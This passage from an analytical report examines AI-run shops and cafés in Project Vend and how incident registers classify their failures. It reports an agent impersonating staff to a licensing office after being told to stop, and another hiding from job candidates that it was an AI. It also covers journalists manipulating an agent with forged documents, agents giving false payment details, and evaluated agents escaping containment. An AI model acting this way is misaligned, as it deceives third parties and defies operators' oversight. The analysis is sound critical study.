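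Stern felt that Claudius had become a real colleague over the three weeks, one whom people in the newsroom teased on Slack and joined forces to outwit. She thought people were closer to accepting AI colleagues than to making money from them. She also asked readers to imagine the same group effort directed at something more important than the fresh emu eggs that the journalists almost got Claudius to buy. Such an effort could help a company get work done or help criminals get paid.

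Anthropic could hardly have been surprised by the first week. It had published Sonnet 3.7's failures as a shopkeeper in June, and in November it gave journalists the same model with no new defences against manipulation. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), a short post on a site about data and statistics, assumes that Anthropic knew what would happen and describes the story as a little less amusing for that reason. That assumption is reasonable for the first version. The details of the board coup were harder to predict, but Anthropic's employees had already persuaded the second version to accept an election result without evidence.

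Most of the newsroom failures were test findings rather than incidents, because the organisers expected and invited them. Stern had agreed to the trial, the people who tricked Claudius got the free goods, and Andon Labs could end the trial whenever it wanted. Anthropic's remark that it did not control the setting gives some support to calling them incidents. The money and goods were real, and one purchase was a live betta fish that somebody then had to look after. The fish stayed in the newsroom, and Stern reported that it was well fed. An agent had also misled the colleague who searched for cash beside the machine, and she was simply dealing with it at work. The AI Incident Database, a public register of reported AI failures, lists the trial as a case of unintentional harm after deployment.

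## How incident registers recorded the trials, and the case for and against

Researchers and developers use incident registers to look up past AI failures. One of these, the AI Incident Database, lists the Wall Street Journal trial as number 1313. Another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that works on common economic policies. The monitor has a July 2025 entry on Anthropic's first office shop and a December 2025 entry on the later trials. Both registers class the failures as incidents, but nobody seems to have considered carefully whether the label fits.

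### Incident 1313

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, editor Daniel Atherton names Anthropic as the developer of the system, and the Wall Street Journal and Andon Labs as both its deployers and the parties it harmed. The description reports that the agent repeatedly set prices to zero, approved inappropriate purchases and lost more than its initial budget. The incident's official date is 18 December 2025, the day the newspaper published Joanna Stern's article, because the article doesn't give the exact day of the first loss.

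The database defines a deployer as whoever selected, operated, authorised or deliberately used a system. By that definition Anthropic was arguably a deployer too, since it invited the newspaper and chose which versions of the shopkeeper to try. It matters more that the organisations harmed were, according to the entry, the ones that had chosen to run the agent.

The description doesn't mention that the customers were trying to make the agent fail, or that the event was a trial. Someone reading only the entry would think that a newspaper had let an AI run its vending machine and hadn't expected it to fail. Atherton also blames the agent for approving the purchases, although Stern had to approve every purchase herself in the version that bought the PlayStation. The description is about 460 characters long, slightly under the 500 or so that the database recommends, so Atherton had room for a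 few words about the customers' tricks.

A program labeled the entry "post-deployment" and "unintentional" using a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It put the failure under "lack of capability or robustness" rather than malicious actors and misuse. "Unintentional" means that the outcome was unexpected, given the goal. That fits an agent instructed to make a profit, but it fits the journalists less well, since they set out to get free goods.

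The entry relies on a single report, Stern's article, which is detailed and first-hand. However, her employer is listed as both an alleged deployer and a harmed party. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to consider such ties when they evaluate a source. Anthropic's December report, which also covers the newsroom trial, would have been a useful second source, though Anthropic also has an interest in the story.

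### The first shop's missing entry

Andon Labs and Anthropic ran the first shop together, so an entry about it would normally name Andon Labs. In early August 2026, the AI Incident Database's page on Andon Labs listed only Incident 1313. This is good evidence that the database has no separate record of the first shop, but not proof, because an entry that named only Anthropic would not appear on that page. The editors could also have attached the shop to Incident 1313 as a variant, a distinct event with the same system and similar causes and harms, but the entry shows no variants.

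The first shop had a stronger case for inclusion than the newsroom trial, because Claudius gave customers at Anthropic false payment details, while the newsroom's customers mostly got free snacks. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database's coverage depends on publicity and on how much its editors can process, and that a missing record doesn't mean nothing happened. A lack of publicity can't fully explain the first shop's absence, because TIME and many other outlets covered it. Perhaps nobody submitted it, or an editor considered it a test and left it out.

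### The OECD's machine-written entries

The OECD's July 2025 entry, *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*, labels the first shop an AI incident and puts the loss at over $200. Its reasoning is that an AI system ran the shop, the system's malfunction and poor decisions lost money, and a financial loss is harm to property. The summary mentions that customers were told to pay into a non-existent account, and the entry lists consumers among those affected. But the reasoning does not rely on the invented account and would be the same if Claudius had only sold cubes too cheaply.

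The December entry, the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, has the same label and puts the losses at over $1,000. This time the reasoning covers the tricks, treating the reporters' social engineering as the way the harm happened and the agent's failure to resist it as a malfunction. The summary also mentions illegal offers, probably the onion contract and the underpaid security job, neither of which went ahead. It covers the office and newsroom machines together, so it appears to attribute some of the newsroom's losses to an office business that was making money by then.

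A language model wrote the summaries and the reasoning. Both pages mark them as AI-generated and carry a notice not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor creates an entry. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in different outlets.

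The OECD lists no step in which a person checks the label. The two entries therefore show that a model matched press reports to a definition. They are little evidence that anyone at the OECD considered whether a deliberate trial should count. The word "chaos" in the July title describes the press coverage better than it describes a loss of about $230.

### Applying the OECD's definitions

The definition itself does have human authors and the approval of an OECD committee. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

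- (a) injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property
- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment

An AI hazard has not caused any of these harms but plausibly could.

The first shop's discounts and cube sales were a series of events that resulted from the use of an AI system. Perset and Aranda specify that use includes intentional misuse, so a loss can still fall within the definition when an employee invents a discount code or a journalist forges board minutes. The definition also covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", so it can apply when a person contributed to the harm, as Stern did when she approved the PlayStation. Perset and Aranda count financial harm to an organisation as harm to property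 under (d). A company's $230 loss from its agent selling metal too cheaply therefore meets every part of the definition.

The definition sets no minimum loss. Perset and Aranda put serious incidents in a separate category, but smaller ones still count. Taken literally, the definition makes every sale of a hat at a loss by the second-phase shop an AI incident, even in a week when the business made a profit. It also makes no exception for tests or for owners who have accepted the risk.

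Near misses are hazards under this scheme. The onion contract could plausibly have cost the shop money, a harm under (d). The security job at $10 an hour could have led to a breach of labour rights under (c) if somebody had taken it.

### Applying the AI Incident Database's rules

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public claims without ruling on whether they are true. If the harm has not happened yet, the database calls the problem an issue. For example, a laboratory demonstration that a kind of model is vulnerable to some attack would be an issue.

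Atherton and McGregor turn this definition into five questions for editors: was there a specific event, can the editors identify an AI system, did the system help cause the harm, was there harm or credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and is the evidence adequate? The newsroom trial was a specific three-week event involving a known model. Claudius clearly helped cause the losses, since it made everything free after a customer invented a company rule, which an ordinary vending machine would not have done. Stern's account is good evidence of what happened.

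The remaining question is whether the trial caused harm. Atherton and McGregor count financial loss as harm. The loss can be small, but it should matter "beyond the bare fact of malfunction". It is debatable whether losing a few hundred dollars mattered in that sense to a newspaper that had agreed to the trial and got an article out of it.

The guide also presumes against recording model errors that "remain inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use". The newsroom trial was a test, but its errors had effects outside the test because the agent bought real goods and gave them away. This version of the guide dates from October 2026, months after the entry appeared, though Atherton and McGregor say it keeps the first version's core distinctions.

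The two registers classify near misses differently, even though McGregor was among the experts the OECD thanked for feedback on its definitions. The database records a near miss as an incident if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. The onion contract would probably qualify, because a colleague who happened to know about the law stopped it, but the OECD's register would class it as a hazard.

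The rule excludes harm that a built-in safeguard prevented. That probably rules out the licensing email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which a human reviewer blocked. Atherton and McGregor treat human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so the reviewer counts as a built-in safeguard.

### The case for calling the failures findings

Anthropic described Project Vend as a "free-form experiment" on how well AI could do complex tasks in the real world. The organisers wanted to know where the agent would fail, and they welcomed people's attempts to trick it. They also put up the office shop's money, so its losses were a cost of the research. Employees and journalists knew they were dealing with an AI. Andon Labs could stop the agent, and people handled or approved most of its purchases. Anthropic then published the results, including the embarrassing ones.

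The evaluation organisation METR has a rule that supports this view. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR leaves out evaluations that researchers designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, but includes 18 cases from its own capability tests, in which some agents cheated.

Under the same distinction, the newsroom trial's failures count as findings, because Anthropic set the trial up as red teaming. The first office shop was closer to a capability test, so its failures could still be incidents. The AI Incident Database seems to have done the reverse, listing the newsroom trial but not the office shop. Most of the shops' failures would not get into METR's catalogue anyway, because mistakes such as pricing tungsten badly show incompetence rather than defiance of users.

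Some of the arguments for the label "finding" are weak. Publishing a failure doesn't change what kind of event it was, and accident investigators publish their results too. The power to stop an agent helps only if somebody uses it in time, and nobody stopped Claudius before it gave customers the false payment details.

In October 2026, the security firm Cathedral reportedly used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems during testing that Anthropic had invited it to do. Anthropic confirmed limited access to some business systems and said that Cathedral had not fully followed the testing rules. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* lists the case as an incident despite the invitation.

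Happening during a test does not by itself rule an event out as an incident either. When OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, both the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1604*) and the OECD (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026) recorded an incident.

The better arguments are that the organisers owned the money and that the users knew about the trials, because both bear on whether anyone suffered a loss they had not accepted.

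### The case for calling them incidents

Those who count the failures as incidents can point out that Claudius sold real cubes at a loss. It also gave customers false payment instructions, which none of them had asked for as part of a game.

Both registers define an incident by its harm, and neither makes an exception for operators who intended to learn something. There is good reason for this, because a company can call almost any deployment a trial, a pilot or a beta version. If such a label kept failures out of the registers, companies would use it more often, and the people who lost money would be no better off.

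Fewer of the people involved had also consented than the organisers' account suggests. Stern agreed to the newsroom trial, and the journalists who forged documents were clearly willing participants. But the colleague who looked beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left her was only trying to use the machine. She lost a few minutes, which is too little harm for either register, but if Claudius had promised her something more valuable, she could have suffered a real loss in a trial that someone else had approved.

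The argument is much less convincing when it relies on the organisers' own losses. They also spent money on snacks, equipment and computing, and nobody would call that harm. The money lost through the agent's mistakes is not clearly different, because the organisers were paying to find out how many mistakes it would make, and a couple of hundred dollars was a modest amount to spend on that.

### One event can be both

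A failure can be both a finding and an incident, because "finding" describes what people learned from an event and "incident" describes what happened. Similarly, if a volunteer in a drug trial has a seizure, the researchers count it among the trial's results and also report it as an adverse event, even though the volunteer consented to the risk.

However, the sponsor of a drug trial spends money on drugs that turn out not to work, and nobody reports that as an adverse event. Anthropic's loss on the tungsten cubes is more like the sponsor's loss. A customer whose payment went to the wrong place would be in the volunteer's position.

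One event can be both a useful test result and an incident, but an editor can't decide what to record on that basis, because nearly every mistake in a live pilot teaches somebody something and causes somebody a loss. To sort these mistakes, the editor needs to know who bore the loss, whether they had agreed to it, and whether the effects reached anyone outside the trial.

### Four failures compared

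The table applies these tests, and the registers' definitions, to four of the failures.

| | Who bore the loss | Had they agreed to it? | Did it reach outsiders? | OECD definition | AI Incident Database rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes sold below cost | The organisers | Yes | No | Incident | Doubtful |
| Invented payment account | Any customer who paid | No | Only if the account belonged to a stranger | Incident if a payment went astray, otherwise a hazard | Depends on whether anyone tried to pay |
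| Emails to security | Nobody | No loss to agree to | No | A hazard at most | Probably excluded |
| Free PlayStation | The newsroom trial's organisers | Yes | No | Incident, though largely reversed | Recorded as part of Incident 1313 |

The organisers had accepted the risk of a loss, and the buyers of the tungsten cubes got them at a bargain price. The sales meet the OECD's definition of an incident, but "finding" is the more informative word, because the organisers set up the shop to test whether Claude could make money, and the sales showed that it couldn't price its goods. Calling them an incident as well is accurate but adds only that the money was real. The organisers had agreed to risk only a fixed sum, though, and the case would look different if Claudius had been able to run up debts in their name.

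The PlayStation case is similar, except that a person approved the purchase and Stern later returned the console. Perset and Aranda list reversibility as one dimension of harm, which can help to show how bad an incident was. It is not part of their definition of an incident, so a loss that lasts only until the refund arrives still counts. The incident was minor, but it helped the organisers see how easily people could talk the agent into spending money.

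The newspaper, Andon Labs and Anthropic had all agreed to the trial, so it matters little which of them provided the newsroom's $1,000. The journalists who talked Claudius into its purchases risked nothing of their own.

The word "finding" is least adequate for the payment account. People who ordered from Claudius knew that an AI ran the shop, and some of them enjoyed tricking it. But a customer trying to pay for an order was acting in good faith, and had not agreed to send money to the wrong person just by buying a drink from an experimental shop.

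The right label depends on what the customers did, which Anthropic didn't report. If one of them paid a stranger, that customer bore the loss, and it was an incident under both registers' definitions. If a payment failed because the account did not exist, the OECD would call it a hazard, and it could count as near harm in the database because luck rather than a safeguard protected the customer. If nobody tried to pay, the message would probably count as a product error in the database, as false answers that no one relies on usually do.

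The known customers were Anthropic employees, and the company could easily have repaid them. A refund would have reduced and shortened the harm, but the customer still would not have agreed to be given a false instruction.

The emails to security harmed nobody, because the shop's simulated email never delivered them, so they were not an incident in the OECD's sense. Whether they were a hazard depends on which parts of the setup one imagines changing. They could not have alarmed anyone while the email was simulated, but if the shop had had a working account, they might have distracted security staff from a real emergency, though that would have taken some bad luck.

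Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. They would usually not count this as near harm, because the safeguard worked. The simulated email had much the same effect, because it kept the false messages inside the test. The messages showed how the model behaved when it was confused.

A later case shows how much depends on whether a false message reaches people outside the test. The AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations*, a page of incidents connected with bodies that test AI, includes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that reportedly submitted a made-up homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Claudius's messages were just as unfounded, but the tip went outside the test, and the database lists the police as a harmed party.

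### The costs of recording too much or too little

If a register includes every small loss, its incident counts are hard to interpret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million financial scam that general-purpose AI helped criminals carry out. In a simple count, that scam and the first shop's loss of about $230 would each be one incident, although the scam was more than 100,000 times larger.

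Counts are unreliable for other reasons too. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, and more than a dozen of them concerned Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had gone back through the local press there after seeing reports of manipulated election videos. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Project Vend may therefore appear as several events, since journalists have been writing about it for well over a year.

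Over-recording could also discourage companies from publishing reports on their own trials. Much of what the public knows about the first shop comes from Anthropic's own report. A company that ran a similar trial and kept quiet would have no entry, and someone comparing the two in a register would think the quiet one was safer. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare safety without knowing how much each system was in use, but a company's lawyers may still worry about readers who do so anyway.

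Leaving trials out also has a drawback, because small failures can serve as warnings. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* attributes much of the safety of air travel to shared records of past accidents and incidents, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. An aviation incident doesn't have to cause serious damage, and can be as minor as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Few of the shops' failures came close to a disaster, since a snack shop with $1,000 has little to lose. But the same weakness could be expensive in a larger business, so it is better to discover it when a small shop gives away snacks.

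The current entries serve that purpose badly. A retailer that wanted to let an agent set prices could find Incident 1313, but would have to read Stern's article to learn that the agent gave in to forged board minutes, because the description mentions only the zero prices. A developer searching the database for agents that invent payment details would probably not find Claudius.

More detailed labels would help more than a stricter or looser definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the database already lets researchers classify its incidents in different ways. The editors could add fields for whether the event happened in a trial, who bore the loss and whether they had agreed to the risk. Researchers could then include the newsroom shop when studying how agents fail and leave it out when counting people whom AI had harmed without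 their consent.

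## AI-run shops and cafés open to the public, 2026

Claudius had mostly served colleagues of the people running the trial, and in its first shop it could not send real emails. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to the public. The AI managers could send real emails, and they hired staff, opened accounts with suppliers and wrote to public authorities.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

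Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood and handed it to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's budget was $100,000, according to Stan. It also got a company card and internet access, and was told to set up a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. The shop stocks candles, prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI.

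The shop was otherwise ready on opening day, but Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work there (SFist, 2026). Backlund and Petersson said they did not expect the business to be lucrative. Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days in, listed growing revenue, consignment deals with suppliers and a book club. It also conceded that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper brings people in only once and would not sustain a three-year lease.

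By September the curiosity seemed to have worn off. Slashdot quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, despite the good location. The reporter wanted a can of Olipop soda, but the human clerk wasn't allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to order it from Luna through a telephone receiver. Luna apparently misheard the name and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

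Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000. Revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens, so Luna would have lost money even if the stock, rent and staff had been free. Anthropic never published the cost of running the model in its office shop, so Andon Market gives a better idea of what an AI manager costs.

At $40,000 every five months, the remaining money would last another seven and a half months, until about a third of the way through the lease. It could last longer, because opening a shop costs more than keeping it open. Andon Labs is also probably paying some bills separately. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). At $19 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, their pay alone would come to about $33,000 over five months, leaving only $7,000 plus the shop's small revenue for everything else.

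One of the clerks, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors. It also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asks Carson to pick it up. He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees need time off.

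### The dismissal in August

One employee tested that flexibility by being late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. In August, Luna recommended dismissing the worker. News outlets ran headlines saying that an AI had fired a human, but Luna had been slow to act, and people at Andon Labs had led it to the decision.

Luna wrote a staff handbook with an attendance policy when it set up the shop. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs blog post saying that the handbook later "disappeared from Luna's memory". For months Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action over the contract. It once approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time it told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else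 was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Stan writes that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, while Barmann writes that Luna informed the employee and the other staff. Both could be right if Luna wrote the messages and the company ended the contract. Luna then recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed their first interview.

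Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the case did not show an AI being more ruthless. But he also told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The case is weak evidence on either point, because Andon Labs had found its earlier agents very willing to defer to people. Asking such an agent to reconsider after it has proposed a warning suggests to it that a warning was the wrong answer.

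The case is better evidence about memory, because Luna could write a sensible policy but could not reliably remember that it existed. Simple software that counted late shifts and showed Luna the relevant rule would have brought the problem to its attention months earlier, much as the compulsory price checks helped Claudius.

The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another machine-written entry in its monitor, classes the episode as an AI incident because Luna's decisions cost the store money. The entry's full title wrongly attributes financial losses to the firing. The shop was already losing money before then, and had lost sales by keeping a worker who left it closed for hours.

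### Andon Café in Stockholm

The café opened on 18 April in the Vasastan district, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, drawing on the company's post of 4 May, reports that after Andon Labs sent Mona the lease, it listed tasks including registering a food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Mona also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack.

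Mona made some good deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. If that includes the two deals, they made up more than a quarter of the total, and the café still had to supply the coffee. The headline's "boomed" is therefore generous, especially as it refers to revenue and not profit.

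Mona handled purchasing badly. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would likely explode. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. It also placed ten separate orders with another supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery.

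*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed Mona's limited context window. She told the Associated Press that Mona completely forgets past orders once they drop out of it. That could explain the ten orders in two days, but not the canned tomatoes. Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of them for a menu of fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast. It had remembered the problem but chosen a bad solution. A better record of past orders also wouldn't have included the fact that eggs explode in a high-speed oven.

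### The café's money and its change of model

Reports of Mona's starting budget differ. Landymore gives it as $21,000, about 200,000 kronor at the exchange rate PYMNTS used. A Nextgov/FCW columnist who visited in June saw a starting figure of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, on the café's wall screen (*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). Andon Labs may have added money between the two reports. Landymore writes that Mona had spent over $16,000 of the $21,000 by 12 May. An Associated Press report carried by PBS put sales since the opening at just over $5,700.

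The screen showed 18,486 kronor left, a loss of 93.8 per cent since 15 March. But the count began a month before the opening, so it includes the cost of setting up. If Mona paid the $13,000 deposit out of this budget, the deposit would account for more than two fifths of the loss, and the landlord might eventually return it. The café was losing money on ordinary days too, and had lost 715 kronor before lunch on the day of the visit. At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have run out in 26 days.

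By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, believed the company wanted to compare how the two models managed a business. He found Mona more flexible and less demanding when it ran on Gemini. With GPT-5.5, Mona checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, most of the menu was unavailable, including the cinnamon buns, which Mona hadn't bought.

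The café's switch from Gemini to GPT-5.5 doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two models, even though the premises and at least one barista stayed the same. GPT-5.5 took over with little money left and a stockroom that Gemini had filled. A fair test would start each model with the same stock and budget, preferably more than once.

The new model does not seem to have saved the business. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 12 November 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Ten purchases of 80 kronor each would bring in 800 kronor, about a quarter of the café's daily average in its first two weeks. The café was still open five months after it had only 18,486 kronor left, so Andon Labs has probably put in more money.

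### Effects on people who had not agreed to take part

Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. The online service did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals, so an AI could apply. Mona included a sketch of the site, which it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison quotes both accounts from Andon Labs' post.

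Worse, Mona emailed the city's alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it used another colleague's name. PYMNTS took this account from the company's post, too.

Mona may have understood the instruction as a ban on using that one colleague's name. It may have lost the instruction from its context window, just as it lost track of its orders. Or it may still have had the instruction in context but prioritized replying quickly over following it. The last explanation would be the most worrying, because better memory would not help. Mona's logs could show whether the instruction was still in its context when it wrote the second message.

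The sketch took up a little of someone's time at the police and did no lasting damage. The impersonation misled a public office about who was writing to it, and attributed messages to two employees who could have been held responsible for them. No source reports that the office acted on the messages or that either employee got into trouble. Still, the impersonation came closer to defying the operators than any other failure in these trials.

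Other people lost time as well. One emergency delivery arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Nextgov/FCW describes a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery, possibly the same one, where the driver had no key, door code or place to leave the boxes. Mona also booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff.

In San Francisco, Luna did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Those candidates prepared for and attended interviews without knowing that an AI would make the choice. Mona did better by disclosing that an AI was doing the hiring in the first line of the advertisement that Grzelczak answered.

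### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the café's mistakes amusing until they began to waste the time of people who had not opted in. He wrote on 5 May that it was not ethical to run experiments that "affect real-world systems and steal time from people". He compared the café to AI Village, an experiment whose agents had infuriated the programmer Rob Pike in 2025 with unsolicited thank-you emails. Willison thought the café was worse, because its agent emailed other people to ask them to deal with its mistakes. He proposed that a human operator approve any outgoing action that affects someone else.

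One answer to Willison is that human café owners also submit bad sketches and change their orders at the last minute. The police have a procedure for returning inadequate applications, and suppliers get paid for dealing with difficult customers. A new café run by two disorganised people might have caused as much trouble.

But those two people would be trying to avoid mistakes. Andon Labs opened the café partly to find out which mistakes its agent would make, so it could expect some of them to affect suppliers and officials. The company gets the findings and the publicity, while other people do some of the work of fixing the mistakes. That work is small, but its size doesn't give Andon Labs the right to impose it.

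Andon Labs rejects the general idea behind Willison's proposal, dismissing human sign-off as a mirage in its Y Combinator entry. The newsroom trial partly supports the company's view, since Stern had to approve every purchase in the version that bought a PlayStation. But checking outgoing mail had worked for the company at least once, when a reviewer stopped the licensing email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company's own post on the café also discusses where human oversight "remains essential", according to the summary in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*.

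Andon Labs could also require approval and still learn from what Mona tried to do. A reviewer who blocked an email signed with a colleague's name would know that Mona had tried to send it. The lab would miss only what happened next, such as how an official responded. That information is useful when the agent is doing ordinary business, but it hardly justifies letting the agent impersonate someone.

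An agent that places ten orders with one supplier in two days would soon tire anyone who had to read everything, and tired reviewers miss things. The company could require approval only for messages to public authorities, first messages to new contacts and repeated changes to an order. It could also have the email system add a fixed line saying that an AI wrote the message. Mona could still sign with a colleague's name, but the recipient would have reason to doubt the signature.

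### Andon Labs' defence

Andon Labs explained its reasons for the café in its 4 May post, the day before Willison wrote. It said the café is a controlled environment for finding how AI agents fail before they operate without oversight, and not a commercial venture. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, so nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgement alone. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the company wants to "publicly show the current capabilities of AI". Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that it also wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people.

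Andon Labs also guarantees its San Francisco workers' pay and gives them full legal protections, and in August people at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation before the dismissal. These protections are real, but they don't remove all the risks of having an AI for a boss. According to an April SFist headline linked in Barmann's article, Luna was paying female employees less. The company's assurance about livelihoods also covers only employees, not job candidates who think a person is interviewing them or officials who receive messages attributed to someone who did not write them.

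The argument for finding failures early also has merit. The office shop could not have revealed in 2025 that an agent would impersonate a colleague to a licensing office, because the shop didn't need a licence. Andon Labs itself published the episode, including that its instruction to stop had failed, and other companies can now test their agents for the same behaviour. But this argument supports giving the agent a real task, and Andon Labs could have done that while having a reviewer check Mona's messages to the licensing office before they were sent.

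"Controlled environment" is the weakest part of the defence. Andon Labs controls the lease, the budget and the choice of model, but not the police, the suppliers or the people who walk in. The second impersonation shows that its control over Mona was also imperfect. The phrase fits the first office shop better, because the email there was staged.

### Which reasons for calling it an experiment still hold

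The organisers still bear almost all the financial loss. Andon Labs funded Luna and Mona and signed both leases, and its founders said in advance that they did not expect Andon Market to make much money. The shrinking balances are therefore findings, like the office shop's losses on tungsten. Suppliers may have done some unpaid work because Mona changed its decisions, though no report estimates how much. The company still publishes its failures, and both businesses show their finances on screens that any customer can read.

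Only some of the people affected had consented to dealing with an AI. The baristas knew they were working for one. Business Today writes that most of the café's customers don't know an AI manages it, but there is a screen on the wall and a telephone for speaking to Mona, so anyone who looks around can find out. At Andon Market, customers have to speak to Luna to buy anything. Someone who buys a coffee without noticing the screen has lost nothing. The officials had no choice about dealing with an AI, and by the tests of consent and ownership of loss, the impersonation probably counts as an incident, even if the harm was slight.

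Human control is harder to judge, because the accounts conflict. Fortune reports that Petersson describes the café as having no human "decision-makers", while the SFGate reporter complained that Luna needs people to rubber-stamp any decision. The review of the dismissal fits the reporter's description, but the impersonations, the eggs and the 5 a.m. delivery do not. In Stockholm, a woman from Andon Labs lives near the café and helps with the till and technical problems, but Nextgov/FCW reports that she rarely comes, because Mona is meant to manage without her. People seem to review a decision as serious as a dismissal before it takes effect, but they often step in only after an email or an order has gone out.

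Andon Labs is now inviting others to run such trials. In September it announced Pion, a system that lets people hand a business to agents with email, a phone and access to banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and the company presents it as a way to run many more real-world experiments than it could alone. Each new business would deal with its own suppliers and officials, and Andon Labs' promise to employ the café's staff would not automatically cover the new business's workers.

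## Which of these events a law would have required anyone to report

Andon Labs chose to publish the story of Mona's emails to the licensing office. No AI law appears to have required anyone to report them or the other failures in these trials. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each require AI companies to report certain incidents, but all three set a far higher threshold than the public registers. Under the EU and California laws, an incident isn't exempt just because it happened during a test.

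### Serious incidents in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

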